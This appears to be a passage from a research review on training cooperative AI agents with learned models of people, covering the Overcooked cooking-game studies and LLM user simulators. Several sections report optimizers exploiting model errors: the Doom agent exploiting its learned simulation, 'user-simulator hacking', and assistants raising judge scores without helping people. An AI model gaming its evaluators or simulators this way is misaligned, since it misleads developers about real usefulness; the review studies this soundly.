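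Spencer and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks commonly used to study imitation were too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers had seen in robotics and self-driving cars. Plain behavior cloning did excellently on them because the model could represent the expert's policy, so enough data removed nearly all the error. Good results on these benchmarks therefore don't rule out compounding errors in other settings.

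### Why an optimizer finds the model's mistakes

So far, the model's mistakes have come at random, but when a developer searches for the best plan, the mistakes influence which plan gets chosen. In decision analysis, where a company might rank projects by estimated value, *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate is worth less than estimated, on average, even if every estimate is right on average. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

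In the kitchen, a plan is a policy for the assistant, and its estimated value is its score with the learned human model as partner. Suppose a developer compares 100 plans that would all score 10 with real people, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the best-looking plan has a predicted score of about $10 + 2.5 \times 3 = 17.5$ but still scores 10 with real people. Searching over 10,000 such plans would raise the predicted score to about 21.6 without improving the score with real people.

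In practice, a model's errors are larger in some situations than in others. Suppose 90 of the 100 plans keep people in familiar situations, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the other 10 bring them into unfamiliar ones, where it is 6. All 100 plans are still worth 10. The highest predicted score is about 12.5 on average among the familiar plans and about 19.2 among the unfamiliar ones, so the optimizer picks an unfamiliar plan about 98% of the time. Even with just one unfamiliar plan alongside the 90 familiar ones, it would pick the unfamiliar plan about a third of the time.

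In these examples every plan is equally good, so the developer's only loss is a wrong forecast. The error does more harm if the ten unfamiliar plans would score only 6 with people. The optimizer still picks one of them about 78% of the time, so the average result is 6.9. A developer who ignored the model and picked a familiar plan at random would get 10.

The effect weakens as the true values of the plans move further apart, which Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to some of their simulated figures. The calculations above also treat the errors as independent, but similar plans usually share the same mistakes, so 100 similar plans give an optimizer fewer chances to find a large overestimate than 100 different ones. However, reinforcement learning tries far more than 100 plans, and it keeps adjusting the ones that score well.

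This has happened with learned models of environments. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned simulation of a scene from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs for as long as possible. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. In the least random version of the simulation it survived about 2,086 timesteps on average, but in the real game it lasted 193, slightly less than a player moving at random. When the researchers made the simulation more random, these movements worked less reliably, and the best agent trained this way survived about 1,092 timesteps in the real game.

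### When the learned part is a person

An assistant trains with a simulated partner, as the Doom agent trained against simulated monsters. Suppose nobody in the recordings ever had their way blocked in a corridor, and the network happens to predict that a blocked person steps aside with probability 0.9, when the real probability is 0.3. Pushing through saves the assistant 3 timesteps if the person moves and loses 6 if they don't. Under the network's prediction, pushing through saves an average of $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 6 = 2.1$ timesteps, but with real people it loses an average of 3.3.

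If the model had underrated the corridor instead, the assistant would have avoided it, and the mistake would not have shown in the final policy. A search discards plans that the model underrates, so the mistakes that remain in the chosen plan are mostly overestimates. When the model underrates a helpful plan, the assistant never offers that help.

Both kinds of mistake appear when the loss is written out. Let $\hat{\pi}_R$ be the best response to the model and $\pi_R^*$ the best response to the person. Since $\hat{\pi}_R$ scores at least as well with the model as any other policy,

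$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R^*) - J(\pi_H, \hat{\pi}_R) \;\le\; \big[J(\pi_H, \pi_R^*) - J(\hat{\pi}_H, \pi_R^*)\big] + \big[J(\hat{\pi}_H, \hat{\pi}_R) - J(\pi_H, \hat{\pi}_R)\big].$$

The left side is what the team loses because the assistant trained with a model. The first bracket is how much the model underrates the better policy, and the second is how much it overrates the chosen one.

Compounding error determines how large the brackets can get. By the earlier side-by-side argument, with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, neither bracket can exceed $T^2 R_{\max}\,\epsilon(\pi_R)$, where $\epsilon(\pi_R)$ is the model's average error rate in the states that the person reaches with assistant $\pi_R$ as partner. The recordings measure this rate only for human partners, but the second bracket depends on the rate for the assistant that the search selected because it scored so well with the model.

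The assistant can also change how often the model leaves familiar states. In the calculation above, the model left them with probability 1% per timestep and returned with probability 20%, so it spent about 5% of the time in unfamiliar states. If an assistant earns more reward when the model is in unfamiliar states, training will favor actions that lead it there and keep it there. Suppose this raises the chance of leaving to 10% and lowers the chance of returning to 5%. The model then spends two thirds of the game in states where its actions are guesses, although its error rate on the recordings hasn't changed.

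The same reasoning readily applies to people as well as monsters, but few clear demonstrations of exploitation involve a learned model of a person. Tang and colleagues' simulated crossing comes close, because a planner that relied on the predictor would have favored pushing in. But the researchers tested one fixed plan, not one found by an optimizer, and the simulated driver followed known rules.

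An assistant may score lower with real people than with the human model because it exploits the model's errors, or because people play worse than the model. In the second case, every assistant's score would drop. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to compare assistants trained with the model to assistants trained without it, and check whether the model overestimates the first group's scores with real people by more. The evidence would be stronger if this overestimate grew during training while scores with real people stayed flat or fell.

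## What did the cooking-game experiments show?

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues trained some assistants with a cloned human model and others without one, then tested both kinds with a second cloned model and with 60 people. The assistants that trained with a clone did better overall, although the clones had obvious flaws. Strouse, McKee and colleagues repeated much of the experiment with 114 people in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). Assistants trained with a clone again did better than those trained by self-play, but they did not score significantly higher than agents trained in a population of 32. It is still unsettled whether a clone helps because it plays like a person or only because it makes training more varied.

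### Five floor plans, two models each

| Floor plan | What makes it hard | Recorded games | Clone's score when paired with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room where the cooks easily collide | 16 | Mostly like an average person |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate rooms, one with onions near the pots, the other with the serving area near them | 17 | Mostly like an average person |
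| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop that works only if both cooks go round the same way | 16 | Mostly like an average person |
| Forced Coordination | One cook has the onions and plates, the other the pots and the serving area | 12 | Much lower |
| Counter Circuit | A loop around a long counter, where passing onions across beats carrying them | 15 | Much lower |

The recorded games ran for about 1,200 timesteps, three times as long as the later test games. Carroll and colleagues divided the recordings between the training partner and the proxy human, so each model learned from only six to nine games. They also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the model plays in the simulator while a second network learns to distinguish its play from the recordings, but models trained by behavior cloning performed better in preliminary experiments.

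The last column comes from a closed-loop test, in which each model played 100 games with a copy of itself. The low score in Forced Coordination may be partly due to the floor plan. If either cook gets stuck there, no soup reaches the serving area, whereas a cook in Cramped Room can carry on alone.

The clones got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, without changing anything in the kitchen. A model without memory gives the same probabilities while the state stays the same, so if it is confident about a useless action, it can escape only by chance. Suppose two clones block each other, each repeats its move with probability 0.99, and the standoff ends as soon as either does something else. It then lasts about 50 timesteps on average, an eighth of a test game. People who bump into each other usually sort it out quickly, so the recordings probably contain few long standoffs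 that a model could learn to escape from.

Carroll and colleagues fixed this by hand-coding a rule that makes a clone take a random action once it has been stuck in the same position for three or more timesteps. As far as they could tell, the rule changed the clones' behavior only in the way they intended. But a person may stand still on purpose, for example while a soup cooks for 20 timesteps. If the rule also applies then, the clone makes random moves where a person would wait.

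### Results with the proxy human

Carroll and colleagues compared the clone-trained agent with two kinds of agent trained without human data. One kind learned through self-play. The other learned through *population-based training*, in which several agents (three in this study) train with each other, and copies of the best one, with slightly altered training settings, regularly replace the worst. They also tested the cloned model itself as the assistant.

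To see how well any agent could do with the proxy human, they trained another agent with the proxy itself and called its score the gold standard. This makes it possible to separate two reasons why a self-play agent scores lower with a proxy human than with its own copy. Let $\pi_S$ be the self-play policy, $\hat{\pi}_P$ the proxy's policy and $\pi_G$ the policy of the agent that trained with the proxy. Then

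$$J(\pi_S, \pi_S) - J(\hat{\pi}_P, \pi_S) = \big[J(\pi_S, \pi_S) - J(\hat{\pi}_P, \pi_G)\big] + \big[J(\hat{\pi}_P, \pi_G) - J(\hat{\pi}_P, \pi_S)\big].$$

The first bracket is what the team loses because the proxy is a weaker cook than a trained agent, and no assistant can do much about that loss. The second is what the team loses because the self-play agent was trained with a different partner.

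Self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves and drastically worse with the human proxy. They had trouble matching even the cloned model in the assistant's role, although the clone was a much weaker cook. The gold standard scored lower than self-play agents did with themselves, but far higher than they did with the proxy. The clone-trained agent came closest to the gold standard.

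Asymmetric Advantages was an exception. In one of its two starting arrangements, a team that included the proxy scored higher than a pair of self-play agents. Carroll and colleagues took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had trouble with the role the proxy played.

The remaining performance gap between the clone-trained agent and the gold standard is the loss from training with a wrong model. This loss corresponds to the left side of the inequality at the end of the previous section, with the proxy in place of the person. It could easily be larger with real people, because the training clone resembles them less than it resembles the proxy.

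### The planner that went in circles

Carroll and colleagues also tested planners on the two floor plans where the search was fast enough. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took its own first step, looked at what the partner had done, and planned again. It scored higher with its own copy than the self-play agents did with theirs, but its score also fell drastically with the proxy. Much of the drop seemed to happen because the planner expected its partner to waste no steps, while the proxy, like the people it was copied from, was much slower.

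A second planner used a human model to predict the partner's moves. It did well when Carroll and colleagues gave it the proxy's own model, but when they gave it the other clone, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or no reward.

The loops arose because the planner and both human models always chose the same action in the same state, a simplification that kept the search manageable. If such a game ever returns to an earlier state, it must repeat itself from then on:

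$$s_{t+k} = s_t \;\Rightarrow\; s_{t+k+1} = s_{t+1},\quad s_{t+k+2} = s_{t+2},\ \dots$$

For example, suppose the planner's model predicts that the partner will step out of a narrow passage, so the planner walks in. The partner walks forward instead, and they block each other. The planner has no way to learn from its error, so when it plans again from the same state, it makes the same wrong prediction.

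The published scores probably overstate this planner's performance, because Carroll and colleagues ran the planning games for 100 timesteps and multiplied the results by four. A planner that gets stuck at timestep 50 has cooked for half of a 100-timestep game, but it would have cooked for only an eighth of a full 400-timestep game.

Real people are not deterministic, and many would eventually get out of the way, so endless loops should be rarer with them. Carroll and colleagues did not test planners with people, however. The comparison with the clone-trained agent is still informative, because that agent did well with the same flawed model. Its training partner sampled actions from the predicted probabilities, so the agent practiced with a partner that did not always take the most likely action.

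### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paired each with one kind of agent: self-play, population-trained or clone-trained. Everyone played all five floor plans. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both others on three floor plans and about the same as the better of them on the remaining two.

The kind of agent had a significant effect on the score in an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < .01$). In pairwise comparisons, the clone-trained agent scored higher than the agents trained by self-play ($p = .01$) and population training ($p < .01$).

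This analysis leaves out 41 broken or uncooperative games: 15 with population agents, 11 with self-play agents and 15 with clone-trained agents. If all 60 people played five games, that is about 14% of the data. With the uncooperative games included, clone-trained agents still beat population agents (p < .01), but their advantage over self-play agents fell just short of significance (p = .06). The overall test then gives $F(2,250) = 4.10$, which the paper reports as p < .01, but an $F$ of that size corresponds to a p of about .018.

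There are reasonable arguments for both including and excluding these games. If a person only wants to see the agent fail, the game tells us little about how well the agent cooks with a willing partner, and the exclusions were spread fairly evenly over the agents. But Carroll and colleagues decided to remove these games after looking at the data, and people do test the limits of real assistants. Someone might also stop cooperating because the agent is frustrating to work with, in which case removing the game hides one of the agent's effects.

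Another weakness of the design is that the test counts games, and each person played up to five with the same agent. With about 20 people per agent, a few skilled players in one group could raise that agent's average on every floor plan. Experience with the game matters in these tests. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, the 40 participants generally scored lower with AI agents than the agents did with each other, which the paper attributes to the participants' varied experience.

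Carroll and colleagues also improved their training settings and updated the simulations after the user study, but they did not rerun the study. People therefore played with slightly different agents from the ones in the published simulations. This makes it hard to check for model exploitation by comparing an agent's score with the clone to its score with people.

### Where the clone helped

The benefit of training with a clone varied by floor plan. In Cramped Room, in Coordination Ring and from one starting arrangement in Asymmetric Advantages, the clone was a competent cook and reinforcement learning worked well. In these cases, the clone-trained agent scored higher with people than self-play agents did, and higher than pairs of people did. From the other arrangement in Asymmetric Advantages, the agent had learned to let the human model do most of the hard work, and it did less well. In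 Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of people, and the agent trained with it had wrong expectations of them.

Agents trained without human data did worst, and training with a flawed clone helped, most clearly where the clone was accurate. The study is therefore not evidence that training with a flawed human model ruins an assistant. The planner's failure comes closest to showing this, but it happened with a proxy human.

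Carroll and colleagues call their explanation of the floor-plan results speculation, and five floor plans are too few to test it. The two with poor clones also had the fewest recorded games and may simply be harder. The comparison with human pairs is approximate because the human scores come from the first 400 timesteps of longer games. People might have played the last few moves differently if they had known the game would end there, though Carroll and colleagues expected this effect to be small.

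The study also compared how well different models predicted what people did in the games with AI partners. This tested the clones under distribution shift, because they had learned from games between people. They still predicted people's actions much better than the self-play and population agents' own policies did. Even in their worst mistakes, the clones assigned a probability of around 0.01 to the action the person took, which gives a cross-entropy loss of about 4.6. The other policies were often confidently wrong. Carroll and colleagues set a minimum on the predicted probabilities, which limited the loss from such a mistake to about 6.9 and so made those policies look better than they were.

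Carroll and colleagues attribute the scores to this. A self-play agent in effect uses its own policy as its model of the partner, which is a bad model of a person. The comparison measures only one-step accuracy, though, and because it pools the games with all three kinds of agent, it does not show whether the clone's predictions were worse with some agents than with others. That matters for judging an assistant trained against the clone.

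### People adapted and the clone could not

In Coordination Ring, self-play and population agents usually relied on everyone going in the same direction, clockwise or counterclockwise, for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so agents and people kept colliding until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent was more flexible. It kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to collect a soup, but when taking onions to the pots, it tended to go whichever way the person went.

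The clone-trained agent had a smaller advantage with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out how to get a good result from an agent that didn't adapt to them, which the proxy could not do. This would help the self-play agents most, because they rely most on their partner to adapt. Another likely reason is that the two clones were similar, which would have inflated the clone-trained agent's score in simulation. The published results can't separate these two explanations, but under either one the proxy exaggerated the benefit of training with a clone.

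People also keep changing how they play over several games. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for multiplayer experiments, reports a study in which people played the cooking game repeatedly with an AI partner. Over time they delivered a larger share of the soups themselves, although the team's performance stayed about the same. A developer who watched only the score would not notice this change.

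### A larger study with similar results

Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind rebuilt the game with tomatoes instead of onions and kept the five floor plans. Each of their 114 participants played 20 games of 300 timesteps with a changing sequence of agents, so differences in skill between participants affected the comparison less. Participants earned ten cents per soup, which gave them a reason to cooperate.

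The clone-trained agent again delivered more soups with people than the self-play agent ($p < 0.001$). It did not differ significantly from agents trained in a population of 32, although participants preferred working with it ($p = 0.003$). Strouse and colleagues think the population of three in the original study may have been too small to stay diverse. So the clone-trained agent's advantage over self-play has held up better than its advantage over population training.

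Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per floor plan, which they also divided between a training partner and a proxy human. Their clones again scored better on the same three floor plans and worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, but they did not need the random-action rule. Strouse and colleagues had used larger networks and slightly different input features, and they did not investigate which change made the difference. Cloned cooks therefore do not inevitably get stuck, even when trained on less data.

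In the original experiments, Carroll and colleagues saw their clone-trained agent use both pots in Asymmetric Advantages, depending on the situation. But on floor plans with two pots, the clone-trained agent of Strouse and colleagues strongly preferred one, as did the self-play and population agents, while people used both about equally.

### Did the clone help because it was human?

Carroll and colleagues raised an objection to their own conclusion. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an assistant that trains with it encounters more varied states. This might make the assistant more robust even if the clone is nothing like a person. The hand-written rule for stuck clones would add to the effect.

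They thought this was unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should produce more robust agents than self-play, but its agents had the same trouble with the proxy and with people. The planner that expected an optimal partner also did badly, even though a planner computes its moves afresh from whatever state it is in and so does not depend on training.

The argument from population training is much weaker now, given how much better a population of 32 did. The argument from planning is stronger, because an agent that can handle every state can still fail if it expects the wrong thing from its partner. But this shows only that a wrong model of the partner does harm, not that the clone was accurate enough to explain the gains of the agent that trained with it. The planner that relied on the clone did badly too. The pattern across floor plans is more evidence against the objection,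 since a poor clone also adds variety but seemed to help less.

On the other side, the best agent in Strouse and colleagues' study used no human data. It trained with 32 self-play agents, each saved at three stages: untrained, half trained and fully trained. With people, it outscored the clone-trained agent ($p < 0.001$). When Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained versions, deliveries with the proxy human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. Much of the benefit therefore came from practice with weak and erratic partners, and a clone is such a partner. However, their clone was trained on little data, so this doesn't show how a good human model would have compared.

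Gessler and colleagues add support for the idea that variety of states matters. Before their own experiment, they tried the agents Carroll and colleagues had put online, including the clone-trained ones. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest floor plan, the agents stopped making progress when a person did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. The agents stood in a corner, or kept putting down the same onion and picking it up again. Knott and colleagues had earlier built tests around unusual situations in this game.

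In Gessler and colleagues' experiment, a wider range of starting states helped agents play with unfamiliar partners. But those states came from games among the same ten agents that later partnered each other in the test, so the test was easier than playing with an entirely new partner.

People can also differ more from an agent's training partners than unfamiliar AI agents do, so a test among AI agents can evidently miss a problem that appears with people. In Cramped Room, Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents scored 257 with each other and 259 with their own copies, so unfamiliar partners barely lowered the score. On the same floor plan, however, Carroll and colleagues' participants did better with a clone-trained agent than with a self-play one. The comparison is loose because the two groups trained their agents differently.

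### One agent for every kitchen

Carroll and colleagues conceded that reinforcement learning on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance. They proposed training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force it to learn through self-play the same general habits that people use. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their program generates kitchens by taking the walls of one of the five original floor plans and placing the pots, onions, plates and serving areas at random, while making sure that the cooks can still deliver soup. They trained one agent by self-play on these kitchens for three billion timesteps, excluding the original five.

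Agents trained in a single kitchen generalized very poorly to new ones. On 100 new kitchens, agents trained with a varied pool of partners scored zero, as did agents trained with E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner partly random and adds a network that predicts the partner's actions.

Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play with the agents, 40 in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit. The agent trained on many kitchens had not trained on either layout, but the other agents had trained on the layout being played. It still scored higher with people than agents from ordinary self-play or from the varied pool, though lower than E3T. It also collided with people least often, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to people can score lower when those people use a poor strategy.

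This result confirms part of Carroll and colleagues' guess, because agents trained by self-play without human data worked much better with people once their training covered enough kitchens. E3T's success also fits the rival explanation, since a random partner provides variety without resembling anyone, although E3T learns to predict its partner too.

Training in varied kitchens does not always remove the need to train with varied partners. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents that had trained by self-play on many versions of the game coped with new goal locations, but they still formed private habits about which goal to choose. With a new partner in a new location, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. Zhang and colleagues then found the same ordering with 73 people in the cooking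 game, again in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

Neither Jha and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a clone-trained agent with people, so their results do not show whether human data would still add anything. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to settle the question Carroll and colleagues raised, which would involve training one assistant with a clone and another with a partner that is equally random and equally skilled but not modeled on people, and then comparing how well the two play with human players.

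## Do language models that imitate users have the same problem?

Like the builders of cooking agents, developers who train a chat assistant on whole conversations cannot get enough practice with real people. They therefore have a second language model, called a *user simulator*, write the user's messages. Whether the simulator shares the weaknesses of a cloned cook depends on how developers make it.

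### The user's reply as the next state

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe this kind of training in the terms of reinforcement learning. Let $o_t$ be the conversation up to the user's $t$-th message, and let $a_t$ be the assistant's response to it. The user also has an intent $z$, such as getting a text rewritten concisely. The simulator receives $z$, but the assistant has to work it out from the messages. The simulator then writes the next message $u_{t+1}$, and

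$$P(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, z) = \hat{\pi}_H(u_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, z),$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is the old conversation with $a_t$ and $u_{t+1}$ added. In the kitchen, the next state depended on the human model's move and on the rules of the game. A plain conversation has no pots or counters, so the simulator's reply is the whole change.

When the conversation ends, two other language models, given the intent, grade the assistant's work from 0 to 10, and training makes highly graded behavior more frequent. Suh and colleagues stop each conversation after at most five user messages, a limit that covers 91% of the real conversations in their data.

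The most common way to make a simulator is to instruct a general-purpose language model to *role-play* a user, which takes no human data. Suh and colleagues told the model to stay vague at first, make occasional mistakes and keep its effort low. But developers have trained such models to be helpful assistants, and the models' messages as users tend to be cooperative and well organized.

The alternative is to continue training a language model on messages that real users wrote, which is called *fine-tuning*. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models match real users better than role-playing ones do. *MIMESIS* (2026) adds users' own explanations of why they sent a message, which chat logs leave out.

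This kind of fine-tuning is behavior cloning. It uses the same cross-entropy loss that trained the cloned cooks, but over words and parts of words instead of six moves. Suh and colleagues used 268,636 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models, which is far more data than Carroll and colleagues had.

Researchers often report this loss as *perplexity*, $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per word or word part. Fine-tuning lowered perplexity from 7.43 to 4.22 on conversations that Suh and colleagues had held out of training. The model's uncertainty about the next word or word part fell from roughly that of choosing among seven or eight equally likely options to that of choosing among four.

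### An experiment in which only the simulator changed

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, each with a different user simulator. The copies had the same starting point, judges and training method, and all the simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One role-play simulator wrote the user's whole side of the conversation. Another started with a real person's opening message and wrote the rest. A third did the same but was also given a randomly chosen personality, such as that of an impatient user. The fine-tuned simulator also started with real opening messages.

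The researchers then recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and randomly assigned each to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person picked a topic from a list and worked on it for at least five turns with two unnamed assistants side by side. At every turn they picked the better response, and the conversation continued from that response. A tie counted as half a win for each assistant.

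The assistant trained with the simplest role-play simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the starting assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so people noticed no benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the starting assistant (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-play simulator (53.4 to 61.1).

The researchers also used WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real WildChat conversations. Each task comes with a checklist of about 11 requirements, and three language models not used in training voted on whether a response met them.

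| What the assistant trained with | Checklist items met | Wins against the starting assistant, WildBench | Wins against the starting assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting assistant) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-play throughout | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| The same, with varied personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
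| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% | Not tested |

People in the study saw only the weakest of the three role-play versions. On WildBench, a real opening message alone accounted for 3.0 of the 7.9 points separating this version from the fine-tuned simulator. Part of the difference people noticed may therefore come from realistic openings rather than realistic replies. But the fine-tuned simulator also beat the best role-play version on WildBench, winning 58.5% of direct comparisons.

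The last row of the table raises doubt about whether assistants need to train with simulators. Suh and colleagues trained that assistant to write only the next response in real conversations, and the same judges graded it. It did as well on WildBench as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench favors this method because it also asks for one response to a fixed conversation, so it can't measure whether a good question leads to a better answer two turns later. When Suh and colleagues tested both assistants in simulated conversations, the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher on a 100-point scale. No participant compared the two, so it is unknown whether people would notice the difference.

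WildBench also favors the fine-tuned simulator a little, because its tasks come from the same collection of chats as the fine-tuning data. The user study avoids this problem, but it covered only writing. On WildBench, the choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing (12.9 points) and made no detectable difference for math and coding. Both assistants in the user study also answered the same history at every turn, so the study did not test a whole conversation with either one. Both were far smaller than the assistants that most people use in 2026.

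### Larger simulators and unfamiliar ones

Suh and colleagues found no significant improvement when they tried two newer language models for the role-play with personalities. Assistants trained with the 14-billion-parameter model met 57.5% of checklist items, and those trained with the 32-billion-parameter model met 59.2%, compared with the earlier 57.7%. A more capable model may write more fluent messages without writing more like a user.

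Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants. With simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the trained assistants met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the items. Suh and colleagues suggest that larger models imitate people more closely, since perplexity on held-out conversations fell from 4.85 to 4.22 and then to 4.01. However, most of the improvement in perplexity came between 7 and 14 billion parameters, where the assistant made no significant gain. The increase to 32 billion improved perplexity only a little but brought a clear gain for the assistant. Three sizes are too few to be conclusive, but these results give little support for choosing a simulator by its one-step accuracy.

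Suh and colleagues then paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. They fine-tuned another simulator for this test on WildChat conversations outside the first collection. The table shows average grades out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with role-play throughout | Trained with role-play and personalities | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
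|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play throughout | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores can only be compared within a row, because some simulated users are harder to satisfy than others. The two assistants in the outer trained columns scored nearly the same with a role-playing user, but with a fine-tuned user, the role-play-trained assistant scored almost 10 points lower than the other. A developer who tested it only with the simulated user it trained with would have missed this gap, much as self-play agents in the kitchen looked excellent when paired with copies of themselves.

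When Suh and colleagues tested with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained on role-play that followed a real opening also fell further behind with every turn, but the difference stayed about the same when they tested with role-play. They compare this to compounding error, though the errors here are the assistant's, since they tested both assistants with the same simulated user.

The grades in this table come from the same judges that supplied the training reward. Even with a fine-tuned simulated user, those judges scored the role-play-trained assistant 12 points above the starting assistant, although people saw no difference between the two. The judges and the people evaluated different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But an assistant can also learn to raise the judges' scores without becoming more useful to people, and a better simulated user would not correct that.

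*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a similar result, which it calls "user-simulator hacking", for agents that use software tools on a customer's behalf. An agent trained with a very predictable simulator kept scoring well with it but did worse when a different language model played the customer. Agents trained with a more random version of the simulator were more robust. As with the cloned cooks, some of the benefit of a better partner may come from variety rather than from likeness to people.

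A smaller drop in score on such tests does not always mean that an agent works better with the new users. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents trained with "weak" simulated users, which stand in for people who do not communicate like ideal users, lost less than other agents when the test users changed from strong to weak. On one benchmark, however, they did no better than the others with weak users, and their drop was smaller only because they had done worse with strong users.

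A higher benchmark score also does not guarantee a benefit for people. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), every assistant trained with a simulator beat the untrained one on WildBench. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, every role-play-trained assistant also beat the starting assistant on WildBench, but people could not tell one of them from the starting assistant.

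### Simulators that never resembled people

Role-play simulators and fine-tuned simulators can fail for different reasons. A role-play simulator is not fitted to recordings of users, so it can be wrong even about ordinary conversations. A fine-tuned simulator may be accurate for the conversations in its data but go wrong when the assistant's behavior leads to conversations unlike them. Cloned cooks are prone to this second kind of failure.

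The evidence for the first failure is strong, and much of it comes from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the model with 451 people, who acted out the same 165 requests with the same agent. They also tried 31 simulators.

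The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that played customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. These simulated customers were easy to serve. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite by the researchers' word count, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers also gave more details at once and used less accusatory language.

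Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behavior, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. In a small trial with 50 requests, instructions that described the differences between simulators and people made some features of the messages more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

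Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on retail requests. With GPT-4o as the agent, changing only the language model that played the customer moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then ran the agent five times per request with a simulated customer and chose 18 requests, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. When participants from the United States played the customer, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

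The errors are larger for some groups of requests than on average. Where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. Some of the first difference may be luck. If the agent's true success rate on a request is 30%, it still fails five times in a row about 17% of the time, so a few such requests will end up in the "always fails" group. Luck is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

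The errors also depended on who the user was. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of the requests from speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those from speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a single simulated customer could not match both groups. The simulator's predictions were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

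Other work finds simulators good enough for some purposes. *SimulatorArena* (2025) collects 909 conversations in which people used an assistant for math tutoring or document writing. Simulators that received a profile of the user's background and writing style rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7 on both tasks, where 1 would mean the same order. The paper concludes that these simulators are a practical alternative to human evaluation.

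This does not contradict the τ-bench results, because a simulator can rank assistants in roughly the right order even if all of its success rates are too high. But a ranking that holds for existing assistants may not hold for one trained against the simulator, because training favors whatever that simulator rewards. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same.

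### Old conversations and new assistants

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator on conversations that people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The simulator has therefore learned how people reply to those two assistants. When it is used to train a different assistant, it has to reply to that assistant, which changes with every training step.

Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a changing assistant may steer conversations away from anything in the data, so that the simulator's replies become unrealistic and the assistant can exploit them. This is the same argument about model exploitation as in the cooking game, and it is plausible, but they mention it as a limitation and do not measure the effect.

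Measuring it would require comparing how well the simulator predicts people's replies to the *trained* assistant with how well it predicts their replies in the old conversations. The study with 283 people produced replies to trained assistants, but Suh and colleagues used it to compare assistants, not to test the simulator. They also compared the simulator's messages with real ones on nine measures, such as message length, typing errors and when the user ends the conversation. The fine-tuned simulator was closer to people than role-play on six of them. These comparisons all used recorded conversations, where the assistant's side was already fixed, so they tested one-step accuracy.

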